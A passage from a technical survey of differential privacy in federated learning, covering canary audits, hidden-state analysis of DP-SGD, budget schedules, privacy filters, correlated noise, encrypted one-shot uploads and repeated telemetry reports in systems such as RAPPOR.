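The estimate of 382 is higher than the proven limit of 300, but this is not a violation because the estimate comes from extending a fitted curve. The estimate of 2.7 at ε = 30 is low because the observer does not know which round contains the canary. In that round, the canary's signal is a little over four times the noise's standard deviation, but even when the canary is absent, the largest of 2,048 noise values is typically about 3.4 times the standard deviation. In a simple calculation, the observer decides correctly whether the canary took part about 80% of the time, compared with more than 98% for an observer who knows the round. A server that picks the clients knows the round, so the estimate of 2.7 understates what the server could learn.

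Andrew and colleagues ran a second experiment on EMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by 3,383 people, with one client per person. Training made five passes over the clients. At an analytical ε of 33.8, the estimated ε was 17.9 from all the model changes and 1.20 from the final model. With fifteen passes and an analytical ε of 30, the estimates were 5.97 and 0.99, respectively.

The EMNIST results are harder to interpret because Andrew and colleagues do not explain how the analytical value accounts for repeated passes. In the fifteen-pass version, the noise was 0.22 times the sensitivity, which gives an ε of around 30 for one appearance but more than 200 for fifteen. The audit of all model changes also keeps only the highest cosine from any round. If a canary appeared in every pass, an attacker who summed its cosines over those rounds would do better than this audit.

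### Canaries that appear repeatedly

To isolate the effect of repeated participation, Andrew and colleagues divided the rounds into equal blocks and let each canary appear once per block, for a total of 1, 2, 4 or 8 appearances. The real Stack Overflow clients still took part once. The audit used only the final model. Andrew and colleagues report that the estimates rose sharply with the number of appearances at every noise level on both datasets, but they published the estimates as bar charts without listing the values.

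The arithmetic of the single appearance also predicts how steep the rise should be. A canary sends the same vector every time, so m appearances leave m times the trace in the final model, while the accumulated noise stays the same. If one appearance has a privacy loss of μ₁ and training lasts T rounds, then

$$\mu_{\text{final}} = \frac{m\,\mu_1}{\sqrt{T}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_{\text{all}} = \sqrt{m}\,\mu_1$$

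The second expression is the usual square-root rule for an observer who sees every change and knows when the canary took part.

| Appearances | ε, final model only | Best possible accuracy, final model only | ε, all model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 54% | 100 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 59% | 170 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 67% | 300 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 81% | 550 |

*Calculated for Stack Overflow with the noise that gives ε = 100 for one appearance. These are not measured values.*

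Privacy loss therefore grows faster with repeated participation when the observer has only the final model, though it starts much lower. Hiding the intermediate models helps less as m approaches T. If a client takes part in every round (m = T), both expressions equal μ₁√T.

Unlike these canaries, real clients compute each update from the current shared model, so their updates change direction during training. Only the part that stays the same accumulates in full. A canary that repeats one vector is close to the worst case for the final model.

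*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) audits each round separately. It uses samples crafted so that their updates are as nearly perpendicular as possible to those of the other clients, rather than random vectors. This requires a stronger attacker, who sees every intermediate model and some clients' own updates. For image and language models in realistic settings, the measured ε for a round was four to five times lower than the theoretical limit.

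To estimate the ε for a whole training run, CANIFE converts each round's estimate into an equivalent amount of noise and applies the standard composition rules. The total therefore applies to an attacker who observes every round, even if the company releases only the final model. CANIFE also assumes, without testing, that an attacker can combine the rounds as efficiently as composition allows. Andrew and colleagues use canaries to measure directly what survives in the final model, but their test of all the model's changes uses only the round with the strongest signal. Neither method measures the success of an attacker who knows which rounds a client took part in and combines the evidence from all of them.

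### When hiding the intermediate models helps

The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, even when the developer publishes only the last one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains that nobody knows how to prove the guarantee without this assumption. Researchers call it the hidden-state setting when only the final model is visible, and they disagree about how much extra privacy it provides.

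Theory shows a clear gain for convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Imagine two training runs on a single parameter, one with the canary and one without. At each step the canary pushes the first run away from the second, and the slope of the bowl pulls both towards its lowest point, which multiplies the distance between them by some factor a below 1. Old contributions from the canary fade, and new noise covers what remains. If the canary takes part in every step, the privacy loss of the final model after long training approaches

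$$\mu_{\text{final}} = \mu_1\sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}}$$

With a = 0.9, this is 4.4μ₁, the same as the loss from observing 19 steps, even if training runs for a million steps. If an observer saw every step, the loss would keep growing with √T.

Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved a limit of this kind for losses that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a certain amount. In the same year, Altschuler and Talwar proved one for convex losses when training keeps the parameters within a bounded region. Neural network losses are not convex, so training can move two nearby models towards different minima, and later steps may preserve or even enlarge the difference that a canary made.

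Earlier audits of neural networks in the hidden-state setting found much less leakage than the standard analysis allows. The typical canary was an image with the wrong label, and the auditor tested whether the final model had learned that label. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, suspected that such canaries were too weak. The gradient of a mislabelled image may be smaller than the clipping threshold for much of the training, and the model's error on the image is only indirect evidence that the image was in the training data.

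They replaced the image with a gradient that had the maximum permitted length and was nonzero in only one parameter, chosen before training began. The detector measures how far that parameter moved between the start and end of training. When they inserted this gradient at each of 250 steps, the audit matched the proven limit on image classifiers with many parameters. The final model revealed as much as all the intermediate models together. Real records barely affected the chosen parameter, so the error surface was nearly flat in that direction, a was close to 1, and the canary's contributions did not fade.

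A network with only 68 parameters was harder to audit. Real records moved every parameter noticeably, so picking one at random no longer gave a tight result. Cebere and colleagues first simulated the training to find the parameter that moved least, and their audit came close to the limit again.

They also inserted the gradient only every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, extending the training to keep the number of insertions at 250. The audit then fell short of the limit, and the gap widened as insertions became rarer. The formulas for m appearances predict this, since the steps in between add noise but no signal. μ should be lower than for an observer of every step by a factor of √5, or 2.2, with insertions every fifth step, and by a factor of 5 with insertions every twenty-fifth.

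Cebere and colleagues then asked whether a worse error surface could close this gap. They inserted a canary gradient only in the first step and designed the surface so that every later gradient had the maximum size and a direction that depended on which side of a threshold the model was on. Ordinary training data then carried the canary's effect forward. When batches were large relative to the noise, the final model leaked as much after 25 steps as after one. With small batches, the leak decreased but levelled off above zero, whereas in the convex case it would have continued towards zero.

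In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) independently constructed a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models. Therefore, no proof can show that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy for every loss. Cebere and colleagues point out that the construction implicitly assumes large batches, so it does not cover the case in which hiding the intermediate models may help.

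| Canary takes part in | Error surface | Benefit of hiding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2,048 rounds (Andrew and colleagues) | Ordinary training | Very large |
| Every fifth or twenty-fifth step (Cebere and colleagues) | Ordinary training | Moderate, larger for rarer insertion |
| Every step (Cebere and colleagues) | Ordinary training | None |
| First step only (Cebere and colleagues) | Designed to preserve the trace | None with large batches, some with small ones |

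The results are therefore compatible. Andrew and colleagues' final-model estimates are low mainly because each canary appeared only once in a very long run, not because their random canaries were weak. These estimates apply to ordinary training, while Annamalai's result concerns the worst loss function an adversary could design. Cebere and colleagues doubt that a single record in a common type of network could steer all the other gradients the way the loss surface they designed does.

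Other proofs cover non-convex loss functions, but under restrictions. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge Even for Non-Convex Losses*, proved a limit on privacy loss that stops growing with the number of steps. Their proof requires either a bounded region for the parameters or a strong pull towards zero, which Cebere and colleagues consider unrealistic for large networks. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, also assume a bounded region but relax the conditions on the loss function. Even a limit that stops growing may be too high to be useful.

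In federated learning, the benefit of hiding the intermediate models depends largely on how often a client takes part. In the earlier example of central noise, a phone joins twenty of 200 rounds at μ = 0.5 each. An observer who sees every change and knows which rounds the phone joined could be right up to 87% of the time. If the observer sees only the final model, under ordinary training, μ would be about 0.71 and the accuracy 64%. The 87% limit is proven, but the 64% is a prediction for one kind of attack. For a hospital that joins all 200 rounds, hiding the intermediate models might not help at all.

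Federated learning also makes intermediate models hard to hide, since the server sends them to clients. Andrew and colleagues note that an attacker with many compromised phones could collect some of these models. To collect a large share, the attacker would need to control a significant fraction of the devices, which is hard in a system with between 100,000 and 100 million users.

### Lowering the measured leak

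If audits often find less leakage than the proven limit, a designer could try to reduce the measured leakage without changing the limit. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, do this by removing unusual records during training. After each pass over the data, their method ranks the records within each class by a score, such as gradient size, and drops the few that score highest.

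Removing outliers could easily break a privacy proof, because one person's record might determine which other records remain. Modi and colleagues avoid this by computing each record's score only from that record and the privately trained model. If two datasets are identical except that one contains a canary, every shared record has the same score in both, given the same model. When the canary is among the five highest-scoring records, the method drops it and four others from one dataset, and the same four plus a fifth from the other. The remaining datasets still differ in only one record, so every later step keeps its privacy guarantee and the proven ε does not change.

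They trained 400 models per audit, half with the canary, and gave the auditor only the final model. The proven ε was 10 throughout.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 photographs, without filter | CIFAR-10, with filter | MNIST digits, without filter | MNIST, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the classifier | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
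| Image built from the rarest pattern in the data | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

*Measured ε from Modi and colleagues.*

The filter removed between 6.5% and 10% of the training records. In 24 of 25 comparisons, accuracy on new data fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was a model trained on shopping records, which lost 4.6 points. The measured ε rose in three other tests, perhaps because 400 models are too few to measure small values precisely.

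These results show that the filter finds canaries that look unusual, but an attacker who controls gradients directly can avoid it. When Modi and colleagues planted 500 copies of a canary with gradients just below the filter's threshold, the measured ε for the whole group was 27.3 with and without the filter. In another attack, they planted 500 canaries that pushed one parameter in one direction and 600 weaker ones that together pushed it equally hard in the other. Without the filter, the two groups cancelled out and the measured ε was 4.4. The filter removed the stronger canaries, so nothing offset the weaker ones and the measured ε rose to 27.3. These values describe hundreds of records at once, so they don't contradict the proven limit of 10 for one record.

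Modi and colleagues failed to reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs because they could not control the gradients closely enough. They also tried to design an image that would evade the filter, but the filter removed it within about 17 passes. They acknowledge that a measured ε describes resistance to current attacks and may rise when somebody invents a better one. A low value is less reassuring still if the observer has stored updates from every round, because the canary had already influenced the updates sent before the filter removed it.

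### What membership audits imply for attributes

The formula that converts detection rates into ε also works for the attack on gender. The auditor asks whether a client's owner is a woman or a man, instead of whether a canary took part. If an attack's balanced accuracy is A, then, ignoring δ, the ε for replacing the client's whole dataset must be at least ln(A/(1 − A)). For the illustrative attack with d = 1 and s = 4, this gives lower bounds of 0.2 with one update, 0.9 with twenty and 2.1 with a hundred. The 82.3% that Feng and colleagues measured with all of a client's updates gives a lower bound of about 1.5.

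The illustrative bounds are far below 11.5, the exact ε for twenty updates with the same noise. A canary audit would probably come much closer to that value, because the auditor chooses canaries that are easy to detect. A canary's update has the maximum length and a direction that no real client shares. Detecting canaries easily does not show that an attacker can infer gender, because gender may change an update only slightly, and in a similar direction for many clients.

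A canary audit that detects little leakage is only partly reassuring. If the true ε for a whole client is low, every attribute of that client is hard to infer, so low estimates from client canaries like those of Andrew and colleagues are evidence of protection. But a weak attack can also produce a low estimate, and the estimate applies only to an observer with the same view as the auditor. An estimate of 0.57 from the final model does not apply to a server that has stored twenty separate updates from the phone. The audits by Cebere and colleagues and by Modi and colleagues test single records, so they provide little evidence about a voice present in every recording. Filtering out outliers is no substitute, since recordings of an ordinary woman's voice are not outliers.

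An auditor could test the phone's protection directly by repeating the speech experiment with a classifier trained on equally noisy updates, then converting the classifier's error rates at each n into a lower bound on ε, but none of these audits did so.

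## Defences that limit or ration repeated participation

The phone in the opening example can add more noise to its updates, send fewer of them, or encrypt them. The right choice depends on what the observer sees. Noise that a server adds to the sum of all updates does not protect the phone from the server itself, which may already have stored the phone's twenty updates.

| Defence | Observer reads each client's updates | Observer sees only the shared models |
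|---|---|---|
| More noise from each client | Protects | Protects |
| Fewer updates per client | Reduces the leak | Reduces the leak |
| Correlated noise added by the server | No protection | Protects |
| One encrypted upload | Protects while the key is safe | Depends on who receives the model |
| Training that removes the attribute | May reduce the leak, without a guarantee | May reduce the leak, without a guarantee |

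Fixed groups of clients, discussed earlier, cover the remaining case of a server that sees sums.

### More noise or fewer updates

A client that sends n updates with a noise multiplier of z has a total μ of √n/z, so z must grow in proportion to √n to keep μ constant. Sending five updates instead of twenty cuts μ in half, as does doubling z.

| Updates sent | Noise multiplier | Total μ | Total ε | Best possible accuracy | Illustrative gender attack |
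|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.24 | 11.5 | 87% | 71% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.12 | 5.0 | 71% | 61% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.12 | 5.0 | 71% | 61% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 60% | 55% |

*Calculated with δ = 0.00001 for a change to the client's whole dataset. The last column uses the earlier model with d = 1 and no fixed variation between speakers.*

Spreading the phone's five updates over a year instead of a week makes no difference, because the noise is independent each time.

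If every client multiplies its noise by √20, the server needs twenty times as many clients per round to keep the same error in the average. More rounds do not make up for this. Over twenty updates, a constant signal adds up to twenty times its original size, but the noise also grows to √20 × √20 = 20 times what a single update would have needed. Further rounds therefore help only because clients can recompute their gradients as the shared model changes.

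If each client can send only a limited number of updates, training needs more clients. A run that uses 20,000 updates needs 1,000 phones at twenty updates each, or 4,000 at five each. A federation of ten hospitals can't add enough clients to offset such a cap. Each phone also has to count its own updates, because the server could otherwise exceed the cap by requesting more.

*ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) measured how much local noise reduces performance on two image tasks and two text tasks. Each client had between 4 and 128 training records, so the averages were based on little data.

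| Task | Model score, no noise | Model score, ε = 10 | Membership attack, no noise | Membership attack, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 88.9 | 61.0 | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 34.9 | 19.0 | 68.5% | 63.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 79.6 | 54.0 | 68.2% | 50.6% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 33.2 | 26.0 | 97.9% | 52.0% |

*Results from Fenoglio and colleagues. The model score is accuracy in per cent, except for news summaries, where it measures word overlap with a reference summary.*

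On film reviews, the noise stopped the attack but left the model barely more accurate than random guessing. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that low leakage in such cases may largely mean that the model failed to learn. They also didn't test whether leakage accumulates over rounds. They ran the attack separately in each of up to 250 rounds, without combining information across rounds, and reported the round with the highest average success.

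The speech experiment by Feng and colleagues remains the main test of local noise against an attacker who combines updates, though the attacker's classifier had never trained on noisy updates.

Fenoglio and colleagues instead propose splitting each update among several clients that act as aggregators. With 50 aggregators, each sees 2% of every update, and the clients reassemble exactly the model that ordinary averaging would have produced. This lowered the membership attack to 56.1% on digits and 63.0% on photographs with no loss of model accuracy. The assignment of parameters to aggregators stays fixed, because rotating it would eventually show each aggregator every part of the update.

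Their theoretical limit on the leak grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the digits task, with heavy compression as well, they estimate the limit at about 636 bits over 250 rounds, far more than the single bit needed to reveal gender. The method has no differential privacy guarantee unless clients also add noise. Aggregators that collude can also pool their pieces.

### Equal and uneven spending

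A client with a fixed total budget need not spend it evenly. DDP-SA, the system that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2026, offers two schedules. One divides the total ε equally among T rounds. The other gives more to early rounds, when gradients tend to be larger:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_{\text{total}} \cdot \frac{\alpha^{t-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{i-1}}$$

where α is between 0 and 1. With a total of 10, twenty rounds and α = 0.9, ε falls from 1.14 in the first round to 0.15 in the last, instead of staying at 0.5.

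Both schedules have a total ε of 10, but they don't leak equally. With Gaussian noise, the total μ depends on the sum of the squares of each round's μ. If the noise in each round is inversely proportional to that round's ε, the declining schedule raises this sum by about a third, and the total μ by 16%. It also puts two thirds of the total μ² into the first five updates, compared with a quarter under the equal schedule, so an observer who sees only the start of training would learn much more.

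Wei and colleagues did not test either schedule. Their experiments fitted a three-parameter model to artificial data that followed an exact linear rule, using ε = 0.1 in every round. One test took 2,436 rounds to converge, which makes the total ε 244 by simple addition, or about 47 by advanced composition with δ′ = 0.0001. They discussed inference attacks but did not run any.

Wei and colleagues describe the protection as client-level, but each client clips each record's gradient and scales the noise to the influence of a single record. With two to six clients sharing 6,000 training records, each client had at least 1,000, so the stated ε gives almost no guarantee for a trait shared by all of a client's records.

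Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, recommend the opposite schedule. They argue that the coarse patterns learned in early rounds tolerate more noise than the finer ones learned later. Clients therefore save privacy budget for later rounds by taking part less often in the early ones. When participation is secret, a round's privacy loss falls with the square of the participation rate, so halving the rate cuts the loss to a quarter.

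Suppose a client has a privacy budget of 1 for four rounds, in units that add up across rounds. Dividing it equally allows 0.25 per round. If the client halves its participation rate in the first two rounds, it uses about 0.06 and 0.08, which leaves 0.43 for each of the last two. The noise in the last two rounds can then be 24% lower than with equal division.

| Dataset | No privacy noise | Equal spending | Saving early, spending late |
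|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photographs (FMNIST) | 73.0% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.2% | 76.8% | 80.2% |
| Census income | 78.9% | 60.1% | 72.1% |

*Model accuracy at ε = 10 with 100 clients, from Kiani and colleagues.*

These gains depend on a trusted server. If an observer can see who takes part, halving the participation rate halves the expected number of updates, which reduces μ² by half instead of three quarters. Each client also adds only its share of the noise, and with 100 clients that share has a standard deviation one tenth of the total. The ε of 10 therefore holds against other clients, who see the combined result, but not against a server that reads each update. Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that protection against the server is weaker, and their comparison measures accuracy, not the success of an attack. They also compare using more of the privacy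 budget in later rounds only with dividing it equally, so nobody has yet compared it directly with the schedule in DDP-SA, which uses more of the budget early.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

All these schedules assume that the designer knows the number of rounds in advance. In practice, a server may keep training until the model is good enough, or change the noise after seeing early results. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that the usual composition theorems do not cover these cases, because they require the designer to fix the number of releases and the ε of each beforehand.

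Rogers and colleagues define two tools for the open-ended case. A privacy filter takes a total budget and signals after each request whether to continue or halt, so that the client stops before its privacy loss exceeds the budget, except with a small probability δ. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and reports a running upper bound on the loss. All its readings must hold simultaneously, again except with a small probability.

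Suppose the phone has a total budget of ε = 2, and the server makes five requests with different amounts of noise.

| Round | ε requested | Odometer reading if the phone answers | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | Halt |

The phone refuses the fifth request, so its total ε stays at 1.8. It could still send an update with an ε of 0.2 or less if it added enough noise. Rogers and colleagues prove that adding the ε values in this way is valid for both tools, even when the server chooses each ε after seeing the phone's earlier updates. The δ values add up in the same way.

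Advanced composition needs more care, because someone who can choose when to stop may do so just when the random walk of evidence is unusually high. Rogers and colleagues show that putting the realised values into the standard formula can give an invalid bound. They construct a filter that matches advanced composition up to a constant factor, and prove that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse because its readings have to hold at every moment, not only at the end. Their odometer's extra factor is at most √(log log N) for a dataset of N records, which grows very slowly.

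Later work removed most of the remaining overhead. *DDUO* (2021), a paper on a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, mentions filters and odometers that Feldman and Zrnic developed for Rényi differential privacy, a measure of privacy loss that adds up across releases. In 2023, Justin Whitehouse and colleagues constructed filters that match advanced composition, including its constants. The accounting is simple for Gaussian noise. If a phone adds noise with a standard deviation of twice the sensitivity, each update uses ρ = 0.125, so a filter with a budget of ρ = 0.5 stops the phone after four updates, at a total ε of 5.3 by the standard conversion.

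Feldman and Zrnic's method can also measure each person's privacy loss from the actual size of their contribution instead of the maximum that clipping allows. Phones with small updates could then take part for longer. The measured loss would depend on private data, though, so the phone could not publish its odometer reading, and a server that observes individual phones might learn something from when one drops out. A filter that uses only the number of updates and public noise settings avoids this.

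If the server is not trustworthy, the filter has to run on the phone. It must never reset for an attribute that does not change, because a phone that receives a fresh budget of ε = 2 every month can use a total of ε = 24 in a year. The proofs hold for any attack on the protected unit, including one that averages every update.

### Noise that cancels in the shared model

When a trusted server adds independent noise in every round, the noise accumulates in the shared model, so its variance after 1,000 rounds is 1,000 times that of one round. Researchers found a remedy in 2010 while studying continual release, in which a counter publishes a running total.

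The tree method adds noise to totals over blocks of rounds. For four rounds, it produces noisy totals for each single round, for rounds 1–2, for rounds 3–4 and for all four. The running total after round 3 is the total for rounds 1–2 plus that for round 3, so it contains two noise draws instead of three. Each contribution enters three of the totals, so each total needs three times the noise variance for the same privacy guarantee. This makes the method a poor choice over four rounds but an excellent one over 1,024, where each contribution enters eleven totals and any running total combines at most ten. The noise variance of a running total never exceeds 110 times that of one round with independent noise, whereas adding independent noise each round brings it to 1,024 times by the last round.

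In 2021, Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced DP-FTRL, an algorithm that trains models using the tree method. Its privacy guarantee does not rely on random sampling of clients, which is hard to arrange when phones connect and disconnect. Matrix factorisation generalises the tree method by searching for the noise correlations that leave the least error in the running model.

In a simple case of noise cancelling, the server draws fresh noise in each round and subtracts half the noise that it added in the previous round. If the first draw is 8, the first model contains an error of 8. If the second draw is 2, the server adds 2 − 4 = −2, and the second model contains an error of 6, compared with 10 without the subtraction.

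| After round | Variance with independent noise | Variance with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.75 |

*Noise in the shared model for the same privacy guarantee, relative to independent noise after one round.*

An observer could try to exploit the correlation by subtracting successive models to get each round's noisy sum, then adding half of the previous round's noisy sum to the current one. This leaves only fresh, independent noise, but it also spreads out each client's contribution. A phone that joins in round 1 leaves a full trace in round 1 and half a trace in round 2, with a combined length of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. The fresh draws therefore need to be 12% larger than independent noise would be, and the table already includes this increase.

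Because each contribution is spread over two rounds, the guarantee needs a minimum gap between a client's contributions. If the phone contributes in rounds 1 and 3, its traces occupy rounds 1 and 2 and rounds 3 and 4, so they don't overlap. Their combined length is √2.5, and μ is √2 times that of one contribution. If the phone contributes in rounds 1 and 2 instead, the traces overlap and the length rises to √3.5. Its μ is then 18% higher than promised, although it contributed twice in both cases.

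In 2022 and 2023, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues extended matrix factorisation to clients that return up to k times with a minimum gap. If the trace of each contribution ends before the client may return, the total μ is √k times the μ of one contribution. A longer gap lets the designer correlate noise over more rounds and cancel more of it, and a lower k reduces the noise needed. The Gboard model described earlier had both limits.

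The proofs address repeated observation because they cover an observer who stores every version of the model. But they assume that the server deletes the individual updates and adds its noise honestly, so they do not protect the phone in the opening example. Research on these methods has concentrated on model accuracy at a given ε, and nobody seems to have published a test of attribute inference against a client that returns several times.

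### Sending once

One-shot federated learning limits each client to a single upload, so an attacker has no repeated updates from that client to average. This limit alone does not hide an attribute, since one update without noise was enough to infer gender in the speech experiment.

A one-shot upload may reveal more than an ordinary update, because a client with only one chance to contribute trains for longer on its own data, which brings its model closer to its local optimum. If the client trained to completion and sent the result unencrypted, it would reveal the model that Diana and colleagues used extra rounds to obtain in their active attack.

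*HE-OFT*, published in October 2026, therefore encrypts the upload. Each client starts from the same public language or vision model and trains a small add-on, which it keeps, and a final layer that sorts inputs into categories. It encrypts the change to that layer and sends it once. The server combines the encrypted changes without decrypting them. To answer a query, the server computes the most likely category under encryption, and a group of clients helps decrypt only that answer for the client that asked.

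On five classification tasks with ten clients, *HE-OFT* was 61% to 79% accurate. Clients training alone reached only 20% to 48%, while a model trained on the pooled data reached 89% to 99%. Much of that gap came from very uneven data. The clients' merged one-shot model would be only 71% to 93% accurate even if they published it. *HE-OFT* does not compare these results with ordinary training over many rounds on the same tasks, so the accuracy lost by giving up repetition remains unclear. Encryption also slows the system, so one answer takes 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, or an estimated 1 to 4 minutes with a graphics processor.

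The security proof covers a server that follows the protocol but colludes with some clients. It requires clients to add enough noise during decryption to hide traces of the secret key, but the configuration the researchers measured adds too little. This allows another form of the averaging attack. A client that repeats a query receives the same encrypted answer each time, with fresh decryption noise. *HE-OFT* estimates that about 500,000 repetitions would let a client working with the server average away the noise and recover the key, which would also decrypt the stored uploads.

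The number of repetitions an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so the researchers recommend adding much more noise and rejecting duplicate queries. These measures would make the known attack impractical but would still not satisfy the condition in the proof.

Membership attacks on the combined final layer did no better than chance, even when the attacker had the layer unencrypted. For attribute inference, *HE-OFT* relies on earlier results from Jayaraman and Evans and runs no attack of its own. Neither the membership attacks nor the earlier results concern an unencrypted upload from one client.

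Differential privacy can also protect a single upload. *HE-OFT* reports results for FedAUXfdp, a one-shot method from 2022 that adds noise to what clients send. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and 2.9 points at ε = 0.5, but by 41 points at ε = 0.1. The first two losses are small compared with those Fenoglio and colleagues measured at ε = 10, though the two experiments differ in much more than the number of rounds. FedAUXfdp also starts from a pretrained model, so it has less to learn from the private data.

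A one-shot system limits observations to one per client only if nobody retrains the model. A company that requests a new upload every month has twelve observations of the same phone after a year.

### Removing the attribute from the updates

A client could also try to make its updates carry less information about gender. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict gender from the emotion model's internal values. The emotion model then trains to recognise emotion while making this second network fail, by minimising

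$$L = L_{\text{emotion}} - \lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

where each L is a network's prediction error and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to hide gender.

This is awkward to do on a phone with one owner, because the second network needs examples from both women and men and the phone has only its owner's recordings. If the phone trained the second network on those alone and sent the update to the server, the update would reveal the owner's gender. The designer would have to train the second network on public recordings instead.

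Hiding gender in the model's internal values does not guarantee that the updates won't reveal it. A defence would have to train the model against an attacker who sees the first layer's gradient, where Feng and colleagues found most of the leak. Even then, a different attacker might still infer gender. Adversarial training provides no bound on the leak comparable to differential privacy's ε.

Repeated observation makes any remaining signal easier to exploit. Suppose the method removes three quarters of the gender signal in the illustrative model, reducing d from 1 to 0.25, while the client's noise stays at s = 4. The attack's accuracy falls from 55% to 51% with one update and from 71% to 56% with twenty, but it reaches 71% again with 320 updates. If the client adds no privacy noise, s is much smaller and the attacker needs far fewer updates to reach that accuracy.

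Partial removal of sensitive information could easily look complete in a test with one update, since an attack accuracy of 51% is hard to distinguish from 50%. The emotion model that Zhao and colleagues designed to filter out sensitive information and the altered voices that Tan and colleagues tested both need to be evaluated with many updates from the same client. No published test of either approach seems to have varied the number of updates.

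## Repeated reports in deployed systems

Before companies trained models with differential privacy, they collected noisy reports from the same devices day after day. These reports are simpler than model updates, often only a few bits, but an observer can average them in the same way. To limit this averaging, Google's Chrome browser stored a noisy answer and reused it, Microsoft rounded values so that the stored answer rarely had to change, and Apple capped the number of reports per day. Google later added formal privacy guarantees to federated training in its Gboard keyboard.

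### A noisy answer that the device keeps

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how Chrome collected settings such as the homepage from about 14 million users who had agreed to share statistics. Google wanted to know which malicious programs were changing people's homepages.

Suppose a device reports every day whether its owner is a woman. It gives the true answer with probability 75% and the wrong one otherwise, so each report has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the device draws new randomness every day, a woman's device says "yes" on about 75 days out of 100. If an observer counts 75 yeses, the chance that the true answer is "no" is less than one in a billion trillion.

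Under RAPPOR, the device draws its noisy answer once, stores it and bases every later report on it. An observer who averages the reports converges on the stored answer, which is wrong for one owner in four, so the observer can be right at most 75% of the time. The total ε stays at 1.1 however many reports the device sends.

The device also adds a second layer of noise, which it draws afresh for each report. With one of the paper's settings, it sends "yes" on 75% of days if the stored answer is "yes" and on 50% of days if it is "no".

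| Days observed | New noise every day | Stored answer | Stored answer with second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| 20 | 99% | 75% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 75% | 75% |

*Best possible accuracy in guessing the owner's gender, calculated for the example with both genders equally common.*

The second layer mainly prevents tracking. Chrome encoded a homepage as 128 bits, and a noisy version that never changed would identify the browser almost as well as a serial number. By a rough calculation from Chrome's settings, two reports from the same browser agree on about 70 of the 128 bits when both layers are used, while reports from different browsers agree on about 66. That difference is too small to link two reports reliably, which an attacker has to do before averaging them.

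In Chrome, one report had an ε of 0.53. Erlingsson and colleagues' formula for unlimited reports on the same value gives an ε of about 2.0. They could not calculate ε for an intermediate number of reports without assuming how well the attacker learns the stored string, but they prove that it stays below the value for unlimited reports.

This protection depends on the true value staying the same. Suppose the question is whether the owner visited a hospital that day, and the owner goes every Thursday. The device stores one noisy answer for "yes" and another for "no". The two differ with probability 62.5%, and if they do, an observer can distinguish Thursdays from other days after enough weeks. The observer must then decide whether Thursday is the only day with a visit or the only day without one. Taking the reports at face value gives the right answer 90% of the time, because it fails only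 if both stored answers are wrong, and the observer can resolve most of the remaining doubt with common sense.

A value that changes every day is even harder to protect. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a person's age in days. Each new value needs a new noisy answer, and these related answers accumulate. They suggest stopping after a certain number of reports or increasing the noise exponentially. A person with several devices also has several stored answers, which an observer can average.

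Like age in days, a model update changes between reports, because the client computes it from a shared model that changes every round. A noisy update stored in one round is out of date in the next, and adding the old noise to a new update would expose the difference between the two updates. So although RAPPOR could protect the owner's gender when a phone reports it directly, it offers no simple remedy when the phone sends model updates.

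### Values that change slightly

Microsoft wanted to measure how many seconds people spent in each app, a number that is rarely the same twice. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) handles this variation by rounding the number before choosing a stored answer.

In the simplest version, each device picks a secret threshold once, at random, between zero and the maximum. It rounds usage below the threshold to zero and any other usage to the maximum. It stores one random bit for each of these two values. If a device's threshold is 200 minutes in a six-hour period, it sends the same bit whether its owner used the app for 80, 90 or 120 minutes, so an observer gains nothing by averaging over those days.

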